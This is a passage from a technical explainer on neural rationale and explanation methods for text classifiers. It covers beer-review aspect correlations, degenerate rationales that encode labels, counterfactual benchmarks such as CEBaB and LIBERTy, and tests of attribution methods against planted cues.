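where *X* is the whole review. They measure the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are identical:

*D* = Σ *P*(*y* | *X*) log [*P*(*y* | *X*) / *P*(*y* | *Z*)].

A predictor learns to estimate the rating both from the selected words and from the full review. The generator then adjusts its selection to bring the two predictions closer. Selecting the entire review would make them identical, so the method still needs a penalty on length.

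On the original, correlated beer data, with about 10% of the text selected, the method reached F1 scores of 63.9 for appearance, 65.8 for aroma and 53.1 for palate. F1 combines precision with *recall*, the share of the human-labelled text that the model found. Selecting a short rationale limits recall, so if people labelled a share *a* of the text and the model selects a smaller share *s*, the best possible F1 is 2*s*/(*s* + *a*). For *s* = 10%, that gives about 70 for appearance, 78 for aroma and 89 for palate. The appearance score is therefore close to its maximum (precision was 94.2%), while the palate score is far below its maximum.

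The assumption about labels and text is questionable for beer reviews. Liu and colleagues consider it natural for most datasets because annotators usually label a finished text and don't edit it afterwards, though they mention exceptions such as synthetic images recoloured to match their labels. But BeerAdvocate reviewers chose the ratings themselves, perhaps before writing, and a general impression could have influenced both the ratings and the text. Chang and colleagues' example also includes an arrow from the smell rating to the closing verdict, which the assumption rules out. In either case, other remarks can contain information about the rating that the smell remarks lack, and a rationale that fully satisfied the criterion would have to include those remarks too.

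There is also a question of how much the new criterion differs from the old one. By the chain rule for mutual information,

*I*(*Y*; *X*) = *I*(*Y*; *Z*) + *I*(*Y*; rest of the review | *Z*).

The left side doesn't depend on the selection, so raising the first term on the right lowers the second by the same amount. The maximum mutual information criterion maximises the first term, while Liu and colleagues minimise the second, which is the average of the divergence *D*. With perfect predictors and the same limits on length, the two criteria would rank every selection identically, so any advantage must come from training. Liu and colleagues report that their method converges faster and credit this to its avoiding many local optima.

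### Baselines that change from paper to paper

A better-trained version of the old model largely catches up, as expected if the advantage lies in the training. In *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) retested the generator–encoder model on the correlated beer reviews. Its F1 score for appearance was 60.0, compared with 23.6 in the 2023 paper, which had copied that figure from earlier work.

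| F1 with about 10% of text selected | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator–encoder, 2023 figures | 23.6 | 37.6 | 24.0 |
| Generator–encoder, 2024 figures | 60.0 | 43.5 | 52.4 |
| Invariant Rationalization | 36.2 | 40.1 | 39.5 |
| Minimum conditional dependence | 63.9 | 65.8 | 53.1 |
| Maximum remaining discrepancy | 65.7 | 68.1 | 63.5 |

Minimum conditional dependence's lead over the generator–encoder model shrinks from 40 points to 4 on appearance and from 29 points to less than 1 on palate. It remains large on aroma, where the generator–encoder model's F1 had a standard deviation of 21.7 over five random seeds, probably because some runs went badly wrong while others did well. The figures for Invariant Rationalization also come from earlier work, so the table may understate what that method could do with similar care.

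Other differences in setup make the papers hard to compare. Chang and colleagues trained on 10,000 reviews from the most correlated half of the corpus and required each rationale to be a single run of words. Liu and colleagues drew on the original data without restricting it this way and allowed rationales made of several separate phrases. Zhang and colleagues got much better rationales from one of their baselines just by lowering the learning rate or training for fewer rounds.

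The last row of the table is the 2024 paper's own method, *maximum remaining discrepancy*, which uses a different criterion. It removes the selected text and measures how much the prediction from the rest of the review changes. In the brand example, removing the taste comment changes nothing, because the remaining smell comment predicts the rating with 90% accuracy. Removing the smell comment leaves only the taste comment, and accuracy falls to 75.6%. Selecting taste was worth 0.20 bits under the old criterion but is worth nothing under this one, the same as selecting irrelevant words, so training is less likely to settle on it.

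The criterion has its own weakness when a review repeats itself. If a drinker describes the aroma twice, removing either description alone makes little difference, so the generator has to find both. The method's biggest improvement was on palate, where it beat minimum conditional dependence by 10.4 points.

### Equal amounts of correlated and decorrelated data

Comparisons between papers can't isolate the effect of the correlation because so much else changes. In *Making a (Counterfactual) Difference One Rationale at a Time*, Plyler, Green and Chi (2021) made a cleaner comparison by matching Lei and colleagues' decorrelated subsets with correlated training sets of the same size, from 27,304 reviews for palate to 33,782 for appearance. (They call the corpus RateBeer, but Lei and colleagues' subsets come from BeerAdvocate.) They trained the same kind of model on each set to select 10% of the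 text, and averaged the results over six runs.

| Aspect | Correlated: accuracy | Correlated: precision | Decorrelated: accuracy | Decorrelated: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 76.4% | 56.3% | 81.3% | 86.9% |
| Smell | 79.5% | 45.4% | 78.0% | 79.7% |
| Palate | 82.7% | 35.0% | 68.6% | 46.4% |

For smell, precision was 34 points lower with the correlation left in, while accuracy was slightly higher. For palate, accuracy was 14 points higher on the correlated data even though the rationales were worse. Each validation set was about as correlated as its training set, so a model that relied on other aspects lost little accuracy. Individual runs varied a lot, particularly for palate, where precision on the decorrelated data had a standard deviation of 29 points. But the drop in precision for appearance and smell is large, and the amount of data can't explain it.

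Plyler and colleagues then tried to repair the correlated data by creating reviews in which smell and taste disagree. Their example starts with this review: "This beer smells great. It tastes terrific." Rewriting the first sentence to say that the beer smells awful, and changing the smell label to negative, produces a second review with the same taste remark and the opposite smell label. With both reviews in the training set, the taste remark no longer predicts the smell label.

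The rewriting is automated. An initial rationale model selects the words it treats as being about smell, and a language model replaces them with words typical of the opposite label. Training rewards the language model when the rationale model's prediction changes and when a third network can't distinguish the result from a real review. The results are imperfect. In one published example, caramel malt and toffee now "dominate the nose", but the review still describes a generic aroma without much to pick out.

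The procedure can also make things worse. If the initial model selects the taste sentence by mistake, the rewritten review describes a beer that smells great and tastes awful, with a negative smell label. That teaches the next model to use taste. Plyler and colleagues calculate that when both kinds of remark are equally informative, the initial model has to be right more than half the time for the new data to help. If the proxy is more informative, the new data can help even when the initial model is wrong more often than that.

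On the correlated reviews, the extra data raised precision from 56.3% to 67.8% for appearance, from 45.4% to 61.8% for smell and from 35.0% to 41.2% for palate. More data alone doesn't account for this, because precision for smell was 41.7% when the language model rewrote the selected words without changing the label, and 11.7% when the researchers replaced words with their antonyms. But even the improved smell model was well short of the 79.7% that the ordinary model reached on decorrelated data. Real disagreement inputs, where they exist, seem to work better than manufactured ones.

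### Predicting every aspect at once

The methods so far train a separate model for each rating. Another option is to predict all the ratings together and divide the text among the aspects. Antognini, Musat and Faltings did this with their Multi-Target Masker, which splits each word's probability among the aspects so that no word can fully belong to two of them. In the brand example, suppose that the taste rating also matches the taste comment 90% of the time. Assigning each comment to its own rating yields 90% accuracy on both ratings, while swapping the comments yields 75.6% on both. A model might use the taste comment to predict smell, but the comment is more useful for predicting taste. Antognini and Faltings later built ConRAT, which also selects rationales for several aspects at once.

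*MARE* (Jiang, Duan and colleagues, 2024) drops the restriction and lets a word belong to several aspects. The model adds one special marker per aspect to the start of the review and gradually deletes the words that no aspect needs. When it selected about as much text as human annotators did, its F1 scores were 92.5 for appearance, 92.0 for aroma and 82.0 for palate. These are the highest scores of any method mentioned so far, but Jiang and colleagues trained the model on the decorrelated subsets, so the scores don't show whether it would resist the full correlation. MARE also needs training labels for every aspect, and developers usually have none for a proxy they haven't thought of.

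### Larger language models

MARE uses BERT, but moving to pretrained models has been surprisingly difficult. Liu and colleagues (2023) cite earlier results on decorrelated appearance reviews, in which replacing a small recurrent network with BERT cut the generator–encoder model's F1 score from 72.3 to 14.7. In their own experiments with minimum conditional dependence, the same change raised F1 from 80.1 to 87.1. They could not explain the failures, found the results very sensitive to training settings, and urged researchers to test their ideas on small models until somebody solves the problem.

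*Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) includes an experiment on the beer reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model. The researchers either prompted it with one positive and one negative review and their rationales, or fine-tuned it using only the sentiment labels. It usually produced a rationale in the right format, although the prompted version sometimes added other text. They did not limit the length of its rationales because language models are bad at counting. Its scores are therefore hard to compare with the others, since the best possible F1 depends on how much text a model selects. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) returned to the decorrelated subsets to study a different problem, correlations that the generator itself creates.

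### Replacing a model or diagnosing it

All these methods train a new model to use the right text, rather than find out which text an existing model uses. Liu and colleagues say in the 2024 paper that they aim to explain the connection between a text and its label, not the output of a specific model. Chang and colleagues also accept that rationales chosen by maximum mutual information may contain the wrong text and still accurately reflect the model's behaviour.

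For someone looking for proxy targets, the failed baselines are therefore as interesting as the successes. The generator–encoder model took only 13.5% of its words from sentences about appearance. Although its rationales explained the rating poorly, they probably explained the model well, because the encoder saw only those words. They were strong evidence that it relied on something other than appearance. The 58.0% for Invariant Rationalization describes another model, which was trained to behave differently. If a company already had an appearance model that relied on taste, Invariant Rationalization could give it a better replacement, but the new model's rationales would be a plausible but unfaithful explanation of the old model's predictions.

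The same criteria might help with diagnosis if researchers replaced the drinkers' ratings with the existing model's outputs. The assumption behind minimum conditional dependence would then hold, since a model's output can't affect a review already written, and the drinker's general impression can reach the model only through the text. But the taste remarks would still predict the outputs of a model that relies on smell, so the search could get stuck in the same way. The new predictor might also match the old model's outputs for different reasons, and researchers would still need reviews on which smell and taste disagree to find out.

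## Rationales that create their own signal

A rationale can misrepresent the model even when the data contain no correlated labels. In the generator–encoder design, the encoder (later papers call it the *predictor*) sees only the words the generator selects. The words left out therefore contribute nothing to the prediction, a guarantee that Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) call *certification of exclusion* in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*. Liu and colleagues, who proposed minimum conditional dependence, say that this guarantee ensures rationales are faithful, so researchers can concentrate on making them plausible.

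The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because the generator receives the whole review as input. A sentence that the generator leaves out can't reach the predictor directly, but it can affect which words the generator selects, and the predictor can learn to respond to that selection. *FR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a model that predicts aroma ratings. The reviewer complained that "stale cereal grains dominate" and gave the aroma a low rating. The model correctly predicted a negative rating, but its rationale was a single dash. According to the researchers, the generator had come to select a dash in negative reviews and avoid it in positive ones, so the predictor only had to check for a dash. The rationale doesn't show which remark in the review led the generator to select it.

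Limiting the rationale's length doesn't prevent this. The choice of one word from a 145-word review can carry up to log₂ 145 ≈ 7.2 bits of information, and encoding a positive or negative label takes only one bit. A length penalty even favours the dash, because it is shorter than any phrase about the grains.

### Degeneration and the complement predictor

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) named this failure *degeneration* in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*. In their simplest example, the generator selects the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. The rationale is as short as possible and predicts the label perfectly, but it doesn't explain why the text has that label.

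They noticed that a degenerate rationale leaves the real evidence outside the selection. Their remedy is the three-player model that Chang and colleagues later used for comparison. Its extra network, the *complement predictor*, tries to predict the label from the words left out. If *L*ₚ is the predictor's loss and *L*꜀ is the complement predictor's, the generator pays a penalty of

max(*L*ₚ − *L*꜀ + *h*, 0),

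which disappears only when the complement predictor does worse than the predictor by at least a margin *h*. Selecting a dash and leaving the stale grains behind would then be expensive.

The same paper introduced an *introspective* generator, which first predicts the label from the full text and then selects words with that prediction as an extra input. The aim was better accuracy, but Yu and colleagues expected it to make degeneration worse, since the generator now has an explicit answer to pass on. They tested both ideas on appearance ratings, with 10% of the text selected:

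| Model | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Generator–encoder | 82.1% | 86.1% |
| Generator–encoder with complement predictor | 83.5% | 86.5% |
| Introspective | 87.1% | 68.4% |
| Introspective with complement predictor | 86.2% | 85.7% |

The introspective model nearly matched the 87.6% accuracy of a network that read everything, but its precision was about 18 points lower than the ordinary model's. Adding the complement predictor restored almost all of the precision and lowered accuracy by one point. In a second test, the reviews contained only the sentences about appearance. The introspective model reached 87.0% accuracy, but a separate network trained on the words it had left out reached 85.8%, so the selection had missed most of the useful evidence. With the complement predictor, the accuracy of the network trained on the left-out words fell to 73.6%.

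Yu and colleagues also found signs of degeneration in the ordinary model. On the appearance-only reviews, with tight limits on rationale length, it tended to select colour words such as "yellow". They suspect that it used some colours to signal a positive rating and others to signal a negative one. Colour is part of a beer's appearance, so some of these words could be real evidence. But the model's accuracy was 76.4%, against 82.3% for a network that read the full text, which suggests that the colours were a poor substitute for the rest of the description.

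### Starting the generator with a code

Natural examples are hard to count because nobody knows in advance which rationales are codes, so Liu and colleagues created one deliberately in 2022. They first trained the generator alone on the decorrelated palate reviews, teaching it to select a review's first word if the rating was positive and skip it if the rating was negative. They stopped this training once the signal reached a chosen accuracy, then added an untrained predictor and trained the two together as usual. They also tested their own method, FR, from nearly identical starting points.

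| Accuracy of the planted signal | Plain model: accuracy | Plain model: F1 | FR: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63.1% | 87.2% | 43.9 | 59.6 |
| 66.6% | 83.9% | 42.7 | 63.4 |
| 71.3% | 84.1% | 10.8 | 58.1 |
| 75.5% | 87.6% | 8.8 | 51.0 |

From the second row to the last, the plain model's F1 score falls from 42.7 to 8.8, while its accuracy stays between about 84% and 88%. Without the planted signal, its F1 was 65.5 and its accuracy 90.0%. In the last row, 8.1% of the selected words came from sentences about palate. Those sentences make up 12.4% of the text, so random selection would have been more precise.

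The accuracy figures need careful interpretation because the annotated palate reviews include 785 positive ones and only 20 negative ones, so a model that always answered "positive" would score 97.5%. The experiment shows that ordinary training can fail to remove a code, but it doesn't measure how often a code develops unaided.

FR gives the generator and the predictor a shared text-reading network, with a separate final layer for each. The researchers argue that the predictor normally learns too fast and fits whatever the untrained generator happens to select. In line with this, the plain model did best when its predictor learned at about a fifth of the generator's rate. They prove that a perfectly trained FR model gives the same output for every rationale made entirely of uninformative words, so such words can't carry a code. The proof doesn't cover imperfectly trained models or codes made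 from informative words. Minimum conditional dependence held up better than FR in the same test, with F1 scores between 61 and 63 for the three strongest signals Liu and colleagues tried.

### How a full stop becomes predictive

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) explains these codes as a form of sampling bias. Suppose that half of all reviews are positive, and that every review contains both a full stop and a comma. Neither mark reveals anything about the rating. Now suppose that the generator selects the full stop in 80% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones, and otherwise selects the comma. Among the reviews for which it selected the full stop,

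*P*(positive | full stop selected) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

The full stop had no mutual information with the rating in the original data, but the generator's selection of it has about 0.28 bits. Once the predictor learns to treat a selected full stop as a sign of a positive review, the generator reduces the loss by selecting it in even more of the positive reviews, which strengthens the link between selection and rating.

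To select the full stop mostly in positive reviews, the generator must already use some evidence of which reviews are positive. That evidence might be the remarks about aroma or those about taste, and the selected full stop would look the same in either case.

The researchers support their account with an experiment on aroma reviews. They trained a generator only to meet the limits on how much text it selected and how scattered the selection was, so it picked a random 10% of the text. A predictor trained on these snippets reached about 95% accuracy in training but did poorly on validation reviews. A second predictor, trained on full reviews, scored only about 58% on the same snippets. From this, the researchers conclude that the snippets contained little sentiment and that the first predictor had learned meaningless patterns.

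This is weaker evidence for a code than it may seem. The random generator received no information about the ratings, so it could not signal them to the first predictor, which probably just memorised its training snippets. The 58% may also underestimate the sentiment in those snippets, because the second predictor had never trained on fragments. A model that Yu and colleagues trained on random 10% selections in 2019 reached 65.7% accuracy on appearance. But the experiment shows that a predictor can fit a useless selection almost perfectly during training, which leaves little training signal to push the generator towards better words.

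### Training against an attacker

The 2025 paper's remedy adds an *attacker*, a second generator that selects words to make the predictor give the wrong answer. If the predictor treats a full stop as positive, the attacker can select a full stop from a negative review and the prediction flips. If the predictor relies on real praise, the attacker will have more trouble, because most negative reviews contain little praise to select. Training alternates between two steps:

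1. The attacker learns to select words that the predictor assigns to the opposite class.
2. The predictor learns to give the correct label for the generator's selection and a 50–50 answer for the attacker's.

Mixed reviews complicate this, since the attacker may find real praise in a review labelled negative. The researchers show that the predictor still learns the right direction. In the worst case they consider, a positive phrase appears as often in the attacker's selections from negative reviews as in the generator's selections from positive ones. Half of its appearances then push the prediction towards 100% positive and half towards 50%, so the prediction settles at 75% positive.

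On the decorrelated beer reviews, attacks on the ordinary model succeeded very often. With the extra training, the success rate fell to around 50%, about what random answers would give. The F1 score of the rationales rose by 0.9 to 9.0 points in all nine combinations of aspect and length. But the researchers used a single random seed for all these runs, so the smaller gains could be chance.

The attacker may also reduce the predictor's reliance on a proxy already in the data. If a review praises a beer's look but criticises its taste, the attacker for an appearance model would select the criticism, and the predictor would learn to treat remarks about taste as neutral. This requires reviews that rate the two aspects differently, which correlated data lack.

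### Codes that look like explanations

A dash is easy to recognise as a bad rationale, but Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* that a code can also look reasonable. They imagine a black-box classifier that labels the full text. A selector then picks the first word if the label is positive and the first two if it is negative, and a final classifier recovers the label by counting the words. A complement predictor wouldn't prevent this, because the selector could include all the relevant evidence along with the cue, while the final classifier used only the cue.

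In the disguised version, the selector picks the three most positive words in the text if the black box outputs "positive", and the three most negative if it outputs "negative". A single neural network could learn to imitate both steps. People would find the rationales convincing but learn nothing from them about how the black box reached its decision.

Zheng and colleagues also tested two real rationale models on sentences from film reviews. They replaced one word at a time with a near-synonym and kept the cases in which the prediction stayed the same. The rationale changed in 33.5% of these cases for one model and 22.6% for the other. In the less stable model, over 70% of the changes affected words other than the one replaced. Graduate students who knew machine learning then tried to match rationales to the original and altered sentences, and got 45 of 80 right, close to chance. These results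 show that the selection is hard to understand, but they don't show that it carries a code, because a sentence may contain several adequate rationales and a small edit could change which one the model selects.

The problem also occurs with images. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, trained an existing explanation method to select one pixel from an image of a handwritten digit. Its predictor identified the digit with 96% accuracy because the pixel's position encoded the selector's answer. The paper also describes inputs that matter but never appear in the explanation. Suppose that one measurement decides which of two groups of other measurements determines the outcome. The selector can use the deciding measurement to choose the appropriate group, and the predictor can infer from the group it receives which one determines the outcome. The deciding measurement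 therefore never needs to be selected, even though it affects every prediction.

Their test for codes, EVAL-X, uses a separate evaluator trained on random subsets of the input. Each feature has an even chance of being included, whatever the label, so the evaluator can't learn the selector's code. If it does badly on the selected features, the selector was probably encoding an answer in its choice. This should catch the pixel and the dash, but not necessarily the disguised selector. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) deliberately encoded predictions using words statistically associated with each label. With ten words per film review, the evaluator reached 83.7% accuracy and the test did not detect the code. Such words do predict the label, so the evaluator can do well on them even when they were chosen to encode a prediction.

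Rationale researchers have replied to objections like Zheng and colleagues' mainly by improving the training. In 2021, Yu and colleagues tied the selection to a second predictor with attention over the full text, and suggested that this makes the generator more interpretable. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* treats Zheng and colleagues' cases as another result of the sampling bias that its attacker is meant to correct. The attacker could probably defeat the word-counting code by selecting one word from a negative review. But Zheng and colleagues mainly wanted to understand why the generator selects what it does, and in both methods the generator is still a neural network that nobody has explained.

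### What a rationale reveals about the target

A rationale shows which words the predictor received, but researchers also need to know what influenced the selection to learn which target the whole model tracks. Suppose a smell model's generator relies on taste, picking flattering words from the aroma sentence when the taste is good and unflattering ones when it is bad. Every selected word is about aroma, so the model's precision is 100%, but its predictions follow taste wherever the aroma sentence contains both kinds of word. The 95% precision that Lei and colleagues reported for smell is therefore good evidence that their model tracked smell only if their generator wasn't doing something similar.

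Low precision is ambiguous too. The plain appearance model that Chang and colleagues trained on correlated reviews selected few words about appearance, probably because it relied on other aspects. But its generator could also have processed the appearance sentences and encoded whether they were positive or negative in the position of the 20 words it selected.

The inference is safer when the selection can't vary with the answer. In one of their 2021 experiments, Yu and colleagues trained a palate predictor only on the first sentence of each review, which is usually about appearance, before training it with a generator. After 20 rounds of this pretraining, the generator selected the first sentence in every test review. Because the selection never changed, it couldn't signal the answer, so the predictions must have come from the content of the first sentence. The rationale correctly showed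 that the predictor relied on the wrong text.

For other models, a more direct check is to edit the text that the generator left out of the rationale. If changing the taste remarks from praise to criticism flips a smell prediction, the model is using taste, even if its rationale is entirely about aroma.

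## Restaurant reviews rewritten one aspect at a time, and planted cues

With any trained model, even one that produces no rationale, researchers can edit one aspect of a text and see how the prediction changes. The change shows how much that aspect affects the output, so they can also use it to grade explanation methods. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) is a test of this kind built from restaurant reviews.

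Crowdworkers were paid to rewrite 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable as if one part of the visit had been different: the food, the service, the ambiance or the noise. In an illustrative example, the four-star review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" gets two stars if the lobster is terrible and five if the waiter is friendly. Some edits removed an aspect altogether. Five workers labelled each of the resulting 15,089 texts. For 99% of the edits, most labellers agreed that the edited aspect had the intended value. At 25 cents an edit, the rewriting cost roughly $3,200, so disagreement inputs are fairly cheap to produce once somebody knows which aspects to vary.

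### The causal effect of an aspect

Take two versions of a review, *x* and *x*′, that differ in one aspect. Let *f*(*x*) be the model's output, here its probabilities for one to five stars. The effect of the edit on the model is *f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*), which Abraham and colleagues call the *individual causal concept effect*. An explanation method has to estimate this difference without seeing the edited review. Its error is the average distance between estimate and truth over *n* pairs:

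error = (1/*n*) Σ dist( *f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*), *e*(*x*, *c*′) ),

where *e*(*x*, *c*′) is the method's estimate of what happens when the aspect takes the new value *c*′. Suppose a simpler model gives a review an 80% chance of being positive, and 30% once an edit has spoiled the food. The effect is −0.5, so a method that estimates −0.2 has an error of 0.3.

Averaging the effects over many pairs also shows how strongly the model responds to each aspect. For a version of BERT trained to predict the overall rating, changing the food from bad to good raised the predicted rating by 1.90 stars, and changing the service raised it by 1.42. People's ratings of the edited reviews rose by 1.84 and 0.98, so the model gave service too much weight. All four aspects are legitimate evidence for an overall rating, but the same measurement would reveal if a model meant to rate only the food also responded to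 service.

Abraham and colleagues compared methods on three distances: one for the direction of the effect, one for its size and one for both together. A lower distance is better.

| Method | How it estimates an aspect's effect | Direction | Size | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Subtracts one random prediction from another | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Matching baseline | Finds another review with the desired aspect labels and compares the model's outputs | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
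| CONEXP | Compares average outputs for all reviews with the old and new values | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| S-Learner | Fits a simple model that predicts the outputs from the aspect labels | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| INLP | Removes the directions that linear probes use to read the aspect | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| CausaLM | Trains a new model to lose information about the aspect | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| TCAV | Measures the output's sensitivity along the aspect's direction in the activations | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
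| ConceptSHAP | Divides credit for the prediction among the aspects | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |

Only S-Learner clearly beat the matching baseline, and only on the combined distance. INLP's small lead on direction is within the noise, and when the researchers applied it to GPT-2, its direction score was 1.00, no better than random. CONEXP compares averages, which is a weakness when labels are correlated. If restaurants with good food also tend to have good service, its estimate of the effect of food includes some of the effect of service.

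The comparison is somewhat uneven because the matching baseline and S-Learner use predicted labels for every aspect and the new value of the aspect being changed, while TCAV, ConceptSHAP and CausaLM use neither.

### Generating both versions from a known process

A human edit only approximates the review the diner would have written after a different evening. When two CEBaB workers made the same edit to the same review, the ratings often differed, though usually by no more than a star. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by generating both texts. In one of their three datasets, a set of equations with random noise sets a job applicant's race, gender, education, experience and other traits. The language model GPT-4o then writes a personal statement from those values, following a template and a fictional author's background. To change the applicant's gender,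 the researchers keep the noise, template and background fixed, recompute everything that depends on gender, and have GPT-4o write the statement again with its randomness switched off.

A CEBaB edit changes what a review says about the food and leaves the service alone. In the LIBERTy equations, gender affects education and work experience, so changing gender can change them too. A model that ignores gender and uses only education would still show an effect of gender. CEBaB's kind of edit would therefore show more clearly which evidence a model uses.

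Toker and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on five models. They introduced a score called *order-faithfulness*, the share of comparisons in which a method correctly identifies which of two changes has the larger effect. Random guessing would score about 0.5. The best method, which averaged 0.74, was again a form of matching. It searches for a similar text with the changed concept, using a network trained on the same task to measure similarity. Counterfactual texts written by a language model scored 0.49, although earlier researchers had found that they beat matching on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating human edits, which CEBaB rewards.

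The winning method's average also depends heavily on the model it explains. It scored 0.88 on DeBERTa, an encoder trained on the task much like the matching network, but only 0.70 on GPT-4o. When GPT-4o assessed applicants, the three concepts with the largest effects were work experience, education and race. The method ranked education, work experience and age highest, so it missed race, the concept an employer would probably most want to know about.

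### Finding inserted words

All of these methods need a list of concepts to test. Attribution methods don't, since they score every word in the input. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, checked whether the highest-scoring words are the ones a model relies on. They added made-up words to some training texts and set the labels of those texts by one of three rules:

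- **Single word:** one inserted word means positive and another means negative.
- **Word in context:** the inserted word counts only if a third inserted word is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** the label depends on which of two inserted words comes first.

The extra texts made each dataset 20% larger. Models trained on the enlarged datasets were almost 100% accurate on new texts labelled by the rule, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. This shows that the models trained on the enlarged datasets used the inserted words. It is less certain that models used the punctuation Chang and colleagues put into film reviews, because it matched the verdict only most of the time.

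The attribution methods compute a word's score in different ways. Let *x*ᵢ be the list of numbers that represents word *i*, and let *g*ᵢ be the gradient, which gives how fast and in which direction the output changes as each of those numbers changes. *Gradient length* uses ‖*g*ᵢ‖, and *gradient times input* uses *g*ᵢ · *x*ᵢ. *Integrated gradients* averages the gradient over steps from a neutral input to the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two inputs. LIME masks random sets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs.

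The table gives the share of top-ranked words that were inserted, for film reviews of about 200 words. The LSTM is a recurrent network.

| Method | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: pair | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
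| LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

Every method found the single word in the LSTM, but this didn't predict how well each would do on rules with two words. Gradient length was the best choice for BERT and among the worst for the LSTM, where its score near 0.5 suggests that it typically found only one of the two words. Averaging the numbers in BERT's gradient instead of taking its length reduced the single-word score from 0.99 to about 0.4. Bastings and colleagues ran each experiment on a single trained model, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

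A made-up word is also an unusually easy proxy to recognise, easier than ordinary flavour words would be in the explanation of a smell model.

### Cues that the user does not suspect

Confirming a suspected proxy is a different task from discovering an unsuspected one, and Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested both in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained image classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs after adding a cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. To check whether a model relied on the cue, they added it to images the model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as relying on the cue if it reassigned more than 85% of these images to the cue's class, and compared such models with normal ones that reassigned less than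 10%.

They then compared heat maps from four attribution methods with an ideal map that highlighted only the cue, on a scale where 1 means identical. On tagged hand X-rays, maps from the models that relied on the tag scored between 0.65 and 0.81, so someone who suspected the tag could see it highlighted. But maps from the normal models, which didn't rely on the tag, scored between 0.46 and 0.61. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient method scored 0.71 for the model that used the tag and 0.76 for the model that didn't. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

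To simulate a user who doesn't know about the cue, Adebayo and colleagues compared the two models' heat maps on images without it. They conclude that the maps gave no useful warning. The similarity scores are less clear. For three of the four methods they were between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity by the researchers' rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. But a developer usually has only one model and can't make this comparison, and a difference between two maps wouldn't reveal that a tag caused it.

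The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For models that relied on a cue, the median answer was 4 with no explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation tested. When the researchers told participants about possible cues, the median fell to 2 for those who used TCAV, which measures a model's sensitivity to concepts the user names, and stayed at 3 for the other two methods.

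*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanation methods may be effective for unknown cues. One way to look for such cues is to group a network's activations without naming any concept. In *Cluster Paths* (2025), Kroeger and Bindschaedler trained a network on photographs in which 90% of cats had a red patch and 90% of dogs a blue one. Its accuracy fell from 96.5% to 54% when they randomised the colours. They sorted the activations at each of four layers into two or three clusters and recorded the sequence of clusters each image followed.

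One sequence contained 4,578 images, and 4,576 of them had blue patches. Most were dogs, so that count alone doesn't show whether the network grouped the images by colour or by animal. But 52 were cats, and at least 50 of those had blue patches, which suggests that it grouped them by colour. A person looking through these images might well notice the patches without expecting them, though a less conspicuous cue would be harder to spot. The researchers also knew which cue they had planted.

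### Proposing text cues and testing them

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate both discovery and confirmation for text classifiers. Their main task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The procedure has four steps:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text.
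2. A statistical test keeps the patterns that predict a label, provided that the link also appears in data set aside for checking.
3. A screening step examines texts in which the pattern is present but the correct label is a different one. If the classifier still favours the associated label more than it does when the pattern is absent, the pattern goes on to the next step.
4. GPT-4o edits texts to remove the pattern while preserving the correct label. The pattern's program checks that it has gone, and another language model checks the meaning.

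The result is the average change in the classifier's probability for the associated label *y*:

Δ*p* = *p*(*y* | edited text) − *p*(*y* | original text).

A classifier counts as using a pattern as a cue if Δ*p* is significantly negative and the drop exceeds a minimum size. Of ten patterns that predicted a label in the training data, BERT used nine and RoBERTa, a related model, used six. A model can fail to use even a strong correlation. The odds of a contradiction were ten times as high when the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no", but neither model used this combination.

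On film reviews, the final test confirmed none of the 13 patterns it could examine. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this result correct because the patterns were sentiment words, which are legitimate evidence of the verdict. The edits preserved the verdict, so they had to leave or add other evidence for it. The classifier therefore didn't depend on those particular words, but it may still have used other evidence of sentiment.

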